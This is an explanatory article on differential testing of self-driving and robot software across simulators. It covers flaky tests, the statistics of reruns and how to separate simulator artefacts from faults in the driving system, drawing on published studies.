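# Differential testing of autonomous vehicles and robots: separating errors of the environment from faults of the system

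## What does differential testing compare, and what is an environment-dependent error?

Differential testing is a way to find software errors by giving the same input to two or more comparable systems, or running one system in two or more environments, and examining the differences in the results. Researchers use it on self-driving software and robots, mostly in simulation, where a crash harms nobody. The system under test is the driving software or robot controller being judged. It often contains a policy, a learned model that turns observations into actions. The environment is everything the system runs in: the simulator, its physics engine (which computes motion and contact), its rendering, its settings, the timing of messages and the computing hardware.

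The same driving system can get different results on the same road in different simulators, so testers need to distinguish faults of the system from errors of the environment. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The two-lane road was 70 metres long, with a right-hand bend of curvature 0.24, a left-hand bend of 0.22 and a gentler right-hand bend of 0.08. (Curvature is one divided by the radius, so a larger number means a tighter bend.) The system had to keep the car in the right lane. The simulators were Udacity, which began as a teaching tool; Donkey, which belongs to a kit for small self-driving model cars; and BeamNG, which models vehicle bodies as deformable. The car reached the end of the road in all three, but it stayed in its lane only in Udacity.

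It is unclear whether the steering software has a fault, because the obvious differences between the simulators do not readily explain why they disagree on this road. Udacity and Donkey disagree even though both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, and Donkey agrees with BeamNG even though their physics differ. The researchers also noticed that the Udacity car could not steer as sharply as the other two, and conjectured that this explained many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. On this road, however, only the Udacity car stayed in its lane. The researchers left the causes of such disagreements open, since finding them would probably have meant debugging the simulators' own code.

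### Testing without a known right answer

*Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of robot testing by Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), defines a failure as the system's inability to do what it should, and a fault as the wrong or missing code that causes it. Tests reveal failures, and somebody then has to find the fault. The survey divides a test case into four parts, which it illustrates with a restaurant robot. The precondition is that the robot stands in the kitchen with its map loaded. The input is a command to go to Table 3. The expected outcome is a drive without collisions at no more than 0.8 metres per second, and the postcondition is a stop within 0.3 metres of the table. The simulator and its settings are part of the precondition, so a test moved to another simulator is, strictly speaking, a different test.

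The expected outcome is the hardest part of a test to define. A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, uses the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. The problem is severe for machines that move among people. A robot in a crowded space can choose between several equally good paths, and human experts sometimes disagree about the right manoeuvre in a new situation (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*). *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists the problem as a major bottleneck.

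In practice, testers fall back on simple rules such as "no collision" or "stay in the lane". *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) names leaving the lane as a widely used criterion, but testers must still choose how far out of the lane counts as a failure. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, a contest for programs that generate test roads, a tolerance of 0.5 meant that a run failed once half the car was outside the lane. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco failed a run once the car's centre was more than 2.2 metres from the centre of the lane. If a car drives parallel to a four-metre-wide lane with its centre 2.1 metres from the lane's centre, the run fails under the competition's rule but passes under theirs.

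Differential testing avoids part of this difficulty. It comes from ordinary software. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. Engineers at the computer maker Digital used a computer to generate large numbers of random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. If one compiler gave a different result from the others, the engineers had a possible bug to investigate. Nobody had to design each test by hand or work out beforehand what the program should print. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes a later form at Google, in which engineers run the same input on two versions of a program.

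Some of McKeeman's experience with compilers applies almost unchanged to simulators. Two compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open, just as two cars can take different lines through a bend and both drive safely. Digital found most of the bugs in the comparison compilers rather than in its own. McKeeman also counted command-line options and configuration files as part of the input. The first test with randomly generated options revealed a compiler that could not compile its own header files.

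Digital's engineers held the input fixed and varied the program. Testing one lane-keeping system in three simulators instead holds the program fixed and varies its surroundings. A difference in the results therefore shows directly that the surroundings matter, but is only indirect evidence about the program.

### The closed loop

A driving system influences its own next input, unlike a compiler, which reads its input once. The system's steering moves the car, and the car's new position determines what the camera sees. Closed-loop testing runs the system with this feedback. Each pass through the loop has six steps, and environments can differ at nearly all of them.

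1. The simulator loads the scenario: a specified road or scene, with its actors and their behaviour. Two simulators may build slightly different scenes from one description. A simulator may also build the scene incompletely. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, keeps no record of how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually managed to place.
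2. The simulator produces sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan. Lighting, textures and the camera model vary between simulators, and some skip this step and pass the true positions of objects directly to the system.
3. The system under test computes a decision. Its code is the same everywhere, but the computer may not be. In the three-simulator study BeamNG needed Windows, while Udacity would not run on the Windows machine and went onto a Linux laptop. If the computer is slow or a message arrives late, the system decides on the basis of an old image.
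4. The simulated vehicle or robot carries out the command. The same steering value can produce a sharper turn in one simulator than in another.
5. The physics engine advances the world by a small step of time. It may treat the car as a rigid body, as a soft body, or as a "bicycle model", a simplified formula that merges the wheels of each axle into one.
6. The simulator computes the next observation from the new positions, and the loop starts again.

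Small differences can grow as the car drives. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco set all their simulators to 20 frames per second. At 36 kilometres per hour, a car travels half a metre between frames, so a one-frame delay makes it start turning half a metre later. The next image then shows the road from a slightly different position, which changes the next steering command. By the end of the road the two paths may be far apart, and the distance between them does not show at which step they first diverged.

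The verdict also depends on the environment. *ICSFuzz* (2024) searched for collisions that simulators miss and found scenarios in which CARLA did not register a collision. CARLA's developer confirmed them. Such a run is recorded as a pass even though the driving system failed.

### How testers find the scenarios

Testers rarely draw difficult roads by hand. In search-based testing an optimiser generates the scenarios and earns a reward for bringing the system closer to failure. It needs a fitness function, which gives each run a score, and a threshold that turns the score into a verdict. In the lane-keeping study a road *x* is a list of angles and segment lengths, and its fitness is the largest distance between the car's centre and the lane's centre at any time *t* of the run:

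f(x) = maxₜ |d(t)|, and the run fails if f(x) > 2.2 metres.

The optimiser starts with 20 random roads, runs them, favours those with the highest scores, swaps pieces between them, changes some angles and lengths, and runs the new ones. Because the score is continuous, a near miss scores higher than a safe run, whereas a pass or fail result would treat them the same. This search affects comparisons between environments because it favours any road that scores highly, even if the simulator's own errors raised the score. It also moves towards the failure threshold, so it produces many borderline runs. Deviations of 2.1 metres in one simulator and 2.3 in another give opposite verdicts on nearly identical driving, while deviations of 0.3 and 2.1 metres count as agreement.

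### Four designs of comparison

Studies of driving systems and robots use four designs, which differ in what the tester changes on purpose.

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | System, simulator, settings, scenario | Chance variation, for example in timing |
| Cross-simulator comparison | The simulator | System, scenario | The effect of the simulator as a whole |
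| Configuration comparison | One or more settings | System, simulator, scenario | The effect of those settings |
| Cross-system comparison | The system under test | Scenario, environment | A difference in behaviour between the systems |

*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* reports that CARLA can behave differently in different runs of the same input. A test is flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others although nobody deliberately changed anything. The other designs need reruns as a baseline. Otherwise, if a test fails half the time in each of two equivalent simulators, a single run in each will produce opposite verdicts half the time, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the simulators differ.

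A cross-simulator comparison changes many things at once. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software Autoware Mini in two simulators. One was CARLA, a high-fidelity simulator, which is slow and models sensors and physics in detail. In CARLA, the software had to detect obstacles from simulated laser scans, and the car moved as a rigid body. The other was a low-fidelity simulator, which is fast and simplifies both sensors and physics. It gave the software the true positions of obstacles and moved the car by the bicycle model. If the software brakes in time in the simple simulator but hits the pedestrian in CARLA, the comparison shows that the choice of simulator affects the result, but not whether the cause is perception, the braking physics, or both.

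Configuration comparisons are narrower. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, replayed recorded robot runs with one physics engine setting changed. They made the change shortly before the event of interest and checked that the replay matched the recording bit for bit until then, so any later difference came from that setting. However, a tester can only vary what the simulator exposes as a setting, and an error that persists under every available setting produces no difference.

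Cross-system comparisons are the closest to McKeeman's original method. Yousefizadeh and colleagues searched for CARLA scenarios in which two versions of one driving system, Interfuser, behave differently, to catch updates that make it worse. Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum, in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*, compared five versions of openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on existing image datasets. With the environment held constant, a repeatable difference in behaviour reflects a difference between the systems. Yousefizadeh and colleagues state that differential testing alone cannot solve the oracle problem because it does not assess what a difference means for safety, so they add separate rules for that purpose. Cross-system comparisons also miss simulator defects that make every system fail in the same way.

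### Three kinds of environment-dependent error

An environment-dependent error is a failure that appears or disappears when the environment changes but the system under test stays the same. The term describes a pattern in the results, whatever its cause. A model fault is a defect in the driving software or learned policy. The two can overlap, because a model fault may cause failures only under certain conditions. Three situations produce the pattern.

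A simulator artefact is behaviour that comes from the simulator's own error or approximation and would not occur in the real world. In a case described by Zhou and colleagues, a robot policy lowered a can into a basket and released it. Within one physics step of four milliseconds, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it, and the can flew out. The physics engine had computed an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall where there was none, and had pushed the two apart. The benchmark recorded this as a failure of the policy. When the researchers replayed the same robot actions and had the engine remove the overlap over several steps, the episode passed.

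In other cases, the system and the simulator are mismatched, though neither is necessarily defective. TCP, one of the driving models in the lane-keeping study, had learned to process images in CARLA and failed consistently in Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. After being retrained on data from all three simulators, it drove 16 check roads ten times each in every simulator without a failure. The unfamiliar look and physics of the new simulators most likely caused the earlier failures. Whether to count such a mismatch against the system depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who only wants to know how TCP handles tight bends will want to remove the mismatch before testing, but one who plans to put TCP on real roads has more reason to worry, because those do not look like CARLA either.

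The failure may also come from a real weakness in the system that only some environments expose. For example, Autoware Mini's perception might detect a crossing pedestrian too late. The low-fidelity simulator supplies the pedestrian's true position, so the weakness cannot show there, and only the CARLA run would end in a collision. Software simulation can likewise miss weaknesses that appear on real hardware. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One practitioner explained that software simulation is enough for some functions but cannot expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. To test for these, companies connect a real control computer or a real vehicle to the simulation.

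### Why counting simulators does not settle the cause

A failure in only one simulator is not necessarily caused by that simulator, and the system may not be at fault even when the failure occurs in all of them.

A failure that occurs in only one simulator is equally consistent with a simulator artefact and with a real fault, such as detecting the pedestrian late. Researchers therefore need a convention for classifying such failures, and they use conflicting ones. *SimFusion*, by Sorokin and colleagues, gives priority to the high-fidelity simulator. It treats a failure that occurs only in the low-fidelity simulator as spurious and a waste of effort. A failure that occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator is treated as genuine, and missing it is the worse mistake. The 2025 study by Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco makes no assumption about which simulator is better. The study targets simulator-agnostic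 failures, which recur in every simulator in which the scenario is run, and labels all others "invalid". The collision with the pedestrian would therefore count as a real failure under the first convention and be discarded under the second. The 2025 definition asks for simulators with equivalent capabilities, which reduces the conflict. But the study combines Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG precisely because they differ in physics and rendering, so how equivalent they are is debatable.

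A failure that occurs in several simulators is stronger evidence of a fault in the driving system than a failure in one, since an error specific to one simulator is unlikely to recur in an unrelated one. The 2025 study goes further and assumes that a failure in all three of its simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system. A counterexample occurred in the study's own preparations, when TCP failed in all three simulators until it was retrained on new data.

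Simulators may also share the faulty component. Zhou and colleagues found objects thrown out of place in two robot benchmarks, one running on SAPIEN and the other on Isaac Sim. Both simulators use the PhysX physics engine, so a tester who treated them as independent would have taken their agreement as evidence against the policy. In the benchmark with the can and the basket, even the scripted demonstration program, which receives the exact position of every object, fails in the same way. On that task, the benchmark had skipped 22 starting positions because the script failed there, and in 16 of them the engine had ejected the can.

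The simulators also share the test itself. If a bend is too tight for any car at the prescribed speed, the test will fail in every simulator even though the lane-keeping system is not at fault. This is one reason to reject roads with overly sharp turns, as the 2023 competition did. A badly chosen threshold can likewise produce the same wrong result in every simulator.

McKeeman met this problem with compilers. If several compilers agree and one differs, the makers of the odd one out "can either fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong", and they can appeal to the written C standard for that proof. Simulators have no such standard. They approximate a real machine on a real road, and the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real run is called the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026),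 this gap can mislead testers in two ways. A simulator may raise false alarms by producing failures that do not occur in reality, or it may create false confidence by missing failures that do. Comparing simulators can reduce the false alarms, but it helps against false confidence only if at least one simulator can expose the failure. If none can, the system will pass in all of them despite its weakness.

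## How much does a test result change when nothing is changed?

A comparison between environments needs reruns as a baseline, because a test may change its verdict by chance. The size of this chance variation depends on how often the test fails. If it fails with probability p every time it runs, two runs give opposite verdicts with probability

2p(1 − p).

Two runs of the same test in the same environment disagree most often when the test fails half the time. They then disagree in 50% of pairs, and even at a failure rate of 90% they disagree in 18%. If the failure probability is p in one environment and q in another, single runs disagree across the two with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two environments leaves (p − q)², the part due to the difference between them. Testers need repeated runs in each environment to make this subtraction. The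 real effect can be smaller than the chance variation. For example, a test that fails 90% of the time in one simulator and 50% in the other gives opposite verdicts in 50% of single-run pairs, and chance accounts for 34 of those 50 percentage points.

In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often collisions recur when nothing is changed, using Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Eight test generators produced 6,158 scenarios, and the car collided in 658 of them. The researchers then ran each scenario nine more times with the same software in the same simulator. Each round of reruns reproduced 564 to 598 of the collisions, so 9% to 14% of them disappeared. Across all nine rounds, 471 collisions (72%) recurred every time. If a tester had moved the 658 scenarios to a second simulator and 12% of the collisions had disappeared, that would not have been evidence that the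 simulators differ.

### Where the variation comes from

CARLA and several other driving simulators run on game engines, whose designers care more about smooth motion than about exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews how such an engine can produce different results from the same input.

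One source of variation is the length of the physics step, which many games set to the time the computer needed for the previous frame. A car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour moves 50 centimetres in a 50-millisecond step and 60 centimetres in a 60-millisecond step, so the simulator checks for collisions at different points on the road.

Concurrency can also change the result, because the engine spreads its work over several processor cores and the order in which they finish can vary. This order matters even for addition, because computers round the result of each operation. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that the same operations in the same order always produce the same rounding error, although rounding is often blamed for nondeterminism.

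Rendering adds variation because images can lag behind the physics. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) also noticed that CARLA and BeamNG add random noise to each camera image. The noise imitates a real camera, but it means the driving software never receives quite the same image twice.

The timing of messages can also change a test result. Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, consist of modules that run at the same time and publish their outputs as messages. The planning module, which decides the car's path, uses the latest messages it has received. If a new prediction of a pedestrian's movement arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the old one.

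Finally, the system under test may itself be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a robot policy, GR00T N1.7, that turns randomly drawn noise into actions, so it can move the arm differently even when the image, the instruction and the robot's position are identical. The paper also describes a lift dispatcher that gives varying results in a deterministic simulator because it uses a randomised optimiser.

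Chance and colleagues left out the driving software to measure how much variation the simulator itself produces. Their cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a T-junction in CARLA. The simulator used a fixed physics step of 0.05 seconds and ran in synchronous mode, in which it waits for the controlling program before each step. The researchers ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and recorded the largest standard deviation in the position of any car or pedestrian at any moment. It was under a billionth of a millimetre with pedestrians alone, 3 centimetres with two cars that did not touch, 31 centimetres when two cars collided and 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. All values fell below 1 centimetre once the researchers excluded everything after a collision and all runs in which the processors were more than about 75% busy. A test can therefore determine whether the first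 collision happened more reliably than it can count the collisions that follow.

Large deviations can also be rare. In preliminary tests, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

### How often the verdict changes

Amini and colleagues tested complete driving systems in five set-ups. Four set-ups had four requirements: stay in the lane, keep a distance from other vehicles, keep a distance from fixed objects, and reach the destination. The fifth tested only lane-keeping on an empty road. They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each set-up, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every scenario ten times. They called a test "hard flaky" if its verdict changed between runs, which is the usual meaning of a flaky test. They used "soft flakiness"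 for the gap between a test's highest and lowest fitness scores.

| Simulator | Driving system | Tests whose verdict changed, by requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, made of separate modules | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG, empty road | Built-in autopilot | 1% |

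The last two rows use the same simulator and driving system but have different flakiness rates, so a flakiness rate describes the whole test set-up, not just the simulator. Other traffic probably explains much of the difference. The researchers also could not control the types of the other vehicles or the traffic lights in BeamNG, so some of its "identical" scenarios may have differed.

Discarding strange-looking runs would not solve the problem. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA, with ten runs of each. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one test, where the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the remaining 28, every run looked like normal driving, but the car might hit another vehicle in one run and miss it in the next.

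Flakiness also affects how many failures a search finds. With Pylot, a random search that ran each scenario once found 19 violations of the safe distance to other vehicles. A search that ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst result found 66. Keeping the worst of ten runs is more likely to catch scenarios that fail only occasionally. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten. If a tester ran each scenario ten times in one simulator and once in another, the first would appear to produce more failures even if the two were equivalent.

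Later studies confirmed that flakiness varies widely. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) tested TransFuser++, a newer neural driving system, in CARLA. They cut the 25 long routes of a standard benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes, ran each ten times and counted violations of eight rules. They called 40 scenarios (31%) "potentially flaky" because the counts varied between runs. This definition is broader than a change of verdict, because it includes scenarios with one collision in some runs and two in others.

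At one four-way junction, the same scenario had four different outcomes. The car crossed safely, blocked the junction together with a red car, hit the red car, or first got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcycle. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported from zero to five collisions. The driving looked the same each time, and the variation came from the collision sensor that supplied the test oracle.

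The team also tested MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, with a small neural network as the driver. None of the 200 scenarios was flaky once the researchers made the simulator reinitialise before each one. Before they did this, state left over from earlier scenarios had affected later ones.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin extended the work in 2026 in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a newer version of CARLA and 220 short routes, each built around one dangerous event. Of these scenarios, 96 (44%) were flaky. The scenarios differed from the earlier ones, so the rise does not show that CARLA got worse. In MetaDrive, 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. This fits the earlier result, since at that rate a sample of 200 would contain no flaky scenario 55% of the time. In CARLA, the numbers of collisions with other vehicles and of failures to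 keep up with traffic varied most, while stop-sign violations never varied, so a tester can trust single runs more for some rules than for others.

### Where two runs first diverge

The 2026 study also looked for the first difference between two runs, with each run recorded as an alternating list of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on). If the first difference is in an observation, the simulator has produced different data after receiving the same actions. If it is in an action, the driving system has reacted differently to the same data.

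All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, about 99% of them within the first three observations, so the researchers suspect that the way CARLA sets up a scenario causes the divergence. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and in nine of those the first difference was in an action.

The first difference between runs does not necessarily change the result. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, but 124 of them produced the same violation counts in all ten runs. The study's similarity score also makes the divergence look larger than it is. The score for CARLA falls below 10% within 12 seconds, but it is the product of 480 similarities, so a score of 10% corresponds to an average similarity of about 99.5%.

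Huai and colleagues observed that the planning modules of the driving systems Apollo and Autoware are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same planned path. Developers of both systems confirmed this. The variation arises when the software runs in real time, because the planner does not receive the same messages at the same moments in every run.

The tool DeFT tests the planner separately. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a normal simulation. For each planned path, it works out which messages the planner probably used, preferring the most recent ones published before the plan. It then feeds those messages to the planner again and compares the new path with the original. For Apollo, this reproduced 97% of about 231,000 planned paths exactly, whereas ordinary reruns of the same scenarios reproduced 0.5% on average. For Autoware, nearly all the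 new paths also matched the originals, while the paths in ordinary reruns varied.

A flaky test can reveal a real fault in the driving software, and discarding the test would hide that fault. In one Apollo scenario, a parked vehicle blocked the car's lane and another vehicle was waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, the car stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In the other four, it planned a path alongside that vehicle, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit it. The planner was deterministic, but small differences in timing changed the inputs it received. None of those inputs justified the left turn, so the planner was at fault.

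### How many reruns a claimed difference needs

Some testers keep only failures that recur in every rerun. If they require five failures in five runs, a test that fails 80% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being kept, so the rule discards about two thirds of such tests. The rule also biases later comparisons between simulators. If a tester applies it in one simulator and then runs the kept tests five times in an identical one, 67% of those with an 80% failure rate will pass at least once and may look environment-dependent.

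A better method is to run the test equally often in both environments and compare the failure rates. Suppose it fails in five of five runs in simulator A and in three of five in simulator B. If the simulator makes no difference, the two passes are equally likely to fall on any two of the ten runs, which gives 45 possible pairs. Both passes are in the same simulator in 20 of these pairs, 10 for each simulator. Fisher's exact test therefore gives a p-value of 20/45, or 0.44, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven almost half the time.

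With three runs in each simulator, even three failures in one and none in the other gives p = 0.10. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least four runs in each, and four are enough only if the test always fails in one simulator and never in the other (p = 0.03). With ten runs in each, ten failures against five are enough (p = 0.03), but ten against six are not (p = 0.09).

These figures describe results already collected. Testers planning an experiment also need enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. The next table gives the number of runs needed in each environment for at least an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

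| True failure rates in the two environments | Runs needed in each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7 |
| 100% and 50% | 12 |
| 100% and 60% | 16 |
| 80% and 50% | about 45 |
| 60% and 40% | about 107 |

Ten runs per environment, a common number in these studies, are enough to show that a failure nearly always occurs in one simulator and seldom in the other, but too few to detect most moderate differences. At five minutes per run, running one scenario 45 times in each of two environments takes seven and a half hours.

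Testing many scenarios raises the requirement further, because some will appear different by chance. A simple correction for 220 scenarios divides the 5% threshold by 220. To meet that threshold, a scenario needs at least eight runs in each simulator, and with only eight it must fail every run in one simulator and none in the other. Testers who only want to know whether two simulators differ across the whole benchmark need fewer runs per scenario. Two runs of each scenario in each simulator, 880 in total, are enough to compare the average disagreement between the simulators with the average disagreement between repeated runs in the same simulator.

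All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), based on 10,000 runs of each test on a computing cluster, warns that this may not hold on shared machines. Processor speed, stored files and competing jobs can affect neighbouring runs in the same way, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. If all runs in simulator A happen on a quiet night and all runs in simulator B on a busy morning, the effect of the computer's load may be mistaken for a difference between the simulators. Alternating between the two simulators reduces this risk.

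### What the remedies cost

Fixing random seeds is the easiest remedy. It makes deliberately random elements, such as the behaviour of other drivers, repeat in every run. Synchronous mode and a fixed physics step are also easy to set up. However, Amini and colleagues used seeds wherever the simulators allowed it and ran both simulators in synchronous mode, and still found the flakiness rates in the table above. These settings can also hide real problems. If a simulator waits for slow driving software, the test will not show that the software is too slow for a real road. Fixing the seed of a random robot policy makes its run repeatable, but the test then shows only one of the many ways the robot might act.

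Keeping the computer below 75% load reduces variation but means running fewer simulations at once. Simpler scenarios also reduce variation, but a test on an empty road does not show how a car handles traffic.

Rerunning tests works for any source of variation, but it is slow. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. This check finds common flakiness but is likely to miss a test that fails 1% of the time, since such a test has only about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

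Amini and colleagues tried to avoid rerunning tests by predicting which ones are flaky. They trained classifiers on a scenario's settings and its score in a single run, and counted a test as flaky if its score varied noticeably over ten runs. For Pylot, 92% of the tests that the classifier marked as flaky were flaky, and it found 76% of all flaky tests. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, ranged from 82% to 96% across three set-ups. The highest value, for BeamNG, is less impressive because at least 68% of the tests there were flaky, so marking every test as flaky would have scored at least 81%.

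The researchers then used classifiers to decide when a search should stop rerunning a scenario. Compared with a simple stopping rule based on how far the scores differed, the classifiers reduced the number of simulations for Pylot from 7,391 to 3,631. They needed 17% fewer simulations for CARLA's autopilot, but 6% more for BeamNG. At 5.6 minutes per run, the Pylot reduction saved about 15 days of computing, but the 10,000 runs that supplied the training data had taken about 39 days. The classifier would therefore save computing time overall only after about three such searches. The researchers expect that a classifier may not work for another simulator or driving system, so a cross-simulator comparison would probably need a new one for each simulator.

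Testing one module separately can reproduce a failure without rerunning the whole system. With DeFT, Huai and colleagues reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions every time, and reduced the average time to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on the test generator. They recorded only the messages between modules because recording inside the planner slowed it by 23%, a delay that could change the outcome in a system so sensitive to timing. However, a DeFT test passes as soon as a modified planner produces a sufficiently different path, even if that path is unsafe, so developers still need to rerun the whole scenario after a repair. Valle and colleagues found that shortened tests often fail more reliably than the originals, so shortening a failing scenario can make those reruns more informative.

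## How often do two simulators disagree, and can the disagreement be predicted?

Two simulators can produce nearly the same number of failures and still disagree about which scenarios fail. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) tested PeVi, an industrial pedestrian warning system, in the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver, but does not brake, when a pedestrian is in or near a rectangular area in front of the car.

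In every scenario the car drove along a straight street and a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search algorithm varied five numbers: the car's speed (1 to 25 metres per second), the pedestrian's starting point (one number for the distance ahead of the car, 20 to 85 metres, and one for the distance to the side, 2 to 15 metres), the pedestrian's direction (40 to 160 degrees) and the pedestrian's speed (1 to 5 metres per second). The search tried to minimise three measures:

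- the distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the distance between the warning area and the pedestrian
- the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both keep their current velocity.

A scenario was critical if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the time to collision fell to half a second or less. It was unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Forty 150-minute searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all critical. The number of unsafe scenarios was similar, with 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

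| Scenarios found in | Unsafe in both | Safe in both | Unsafe only in PreScan | Unsafe only in Pro-SiVIC | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 | 133 | 151 | 38 | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 164 | 0 | 24 | 376 of 400 (94%) |

The simulators therefore disagreed on 47% of the scenarios from one search and 6% of those from the other. Each search had selected scenarios that looked dangerous in its own simulator, so neither figure is a disagreement rate for ordinary traffic. Borg and colleagues do not explain why the two rates differ so much.

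Many of the disagreements cannot come from PeVi. Of the 151 scenarios that were unsafe only in PreScan, 106 were safe in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian did not come close to each other. PeVi only issues warnings, so it cannot affect that distance, and the simulators must have moved the car or the pedestrian differently. In the other 45 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian came close in both simulators, but PeVi detected the pedestrian only in Pro-SiVIC. The simulated sensors, the pedestrian's movement or a weakness in PeVi could explain that difference.

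A developer would also have looked for different problems depending on the simulator. Borg and colleagues trained a decision tree on each set of scenarios to find the conditions that best separated unsafe from safe ones. In PreScan, the main condition was a car speed above 68 kilometres per hour, which covered 181 of the 229 unsafe scenarios. In Pro-SiVIC, it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only conclusion that held in both was that PeVi fails at high speed, since every scenario at 72 kilometres per hour or more was unsafe.

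Some of the three measures transferred better than others. The distance to the warning area changed by no more than about a metre in 87% to 88% of the reruns. The time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of the reruns in PreScan and 30% of those in Pro-SiVIC. This measure comes from the simulated sensor, and PeVi sets it to four seconds when the sensor detects nothing. One missed detection can therefore change it from almost zero to four seconds. Borg and colleagues recommend guiding searches with measures that depend less on the simulator's internal components.

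### What it takes to run the same scenario twice

Moving PeVi's tests to Pro-SiVIC took considerable engineering work, much of it during a two-month research visit. The researchers removed the buildings and the pedestrian's shadow from the PreScan scene to make it easier to copy. Even so, the pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman with a different running style in the other, mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC, and only the Pro-SiVIC road had a dirt shoulder.

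The two simulators also communicated with PeVi differently. PreScan and PeVi shared memory and ran in sync, whereas Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds whether or not PeVi was ready. PeVi's simulation was too slow and lost about a fifth of the messages. The researchers therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent values. They report that the lost messages did not affect the results because neighbouring messages were nearly identical.

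A shared file format removes only part of the work of moving a scenario between simulators. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (2023), a review of open-source driving simulators, reports that most use their own map and scenario formats, so testers have to rebuild scenes that already exist elsewhere. OpenSCENARIO is a public standard for describing traffic scenarios, but simulators do not always interpret it the same way. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) converted recordings of German motorway traffic into 174 OpenSCENARIO scenarios and needed separate files for CARLA and for esmini, a lightweight scenario player. The two programs numbered neighbouring lanes in opposite directions, so with an unadapted file the car that cuts in would have started on the wrong side. CARLA also did not support the smooth, sine-shaped lane change in the original files, so the researchers replaced it with a linear one.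 A driving system that brakes in one simulator but not the other may therefore be responding consistently to two different manoeuvres.

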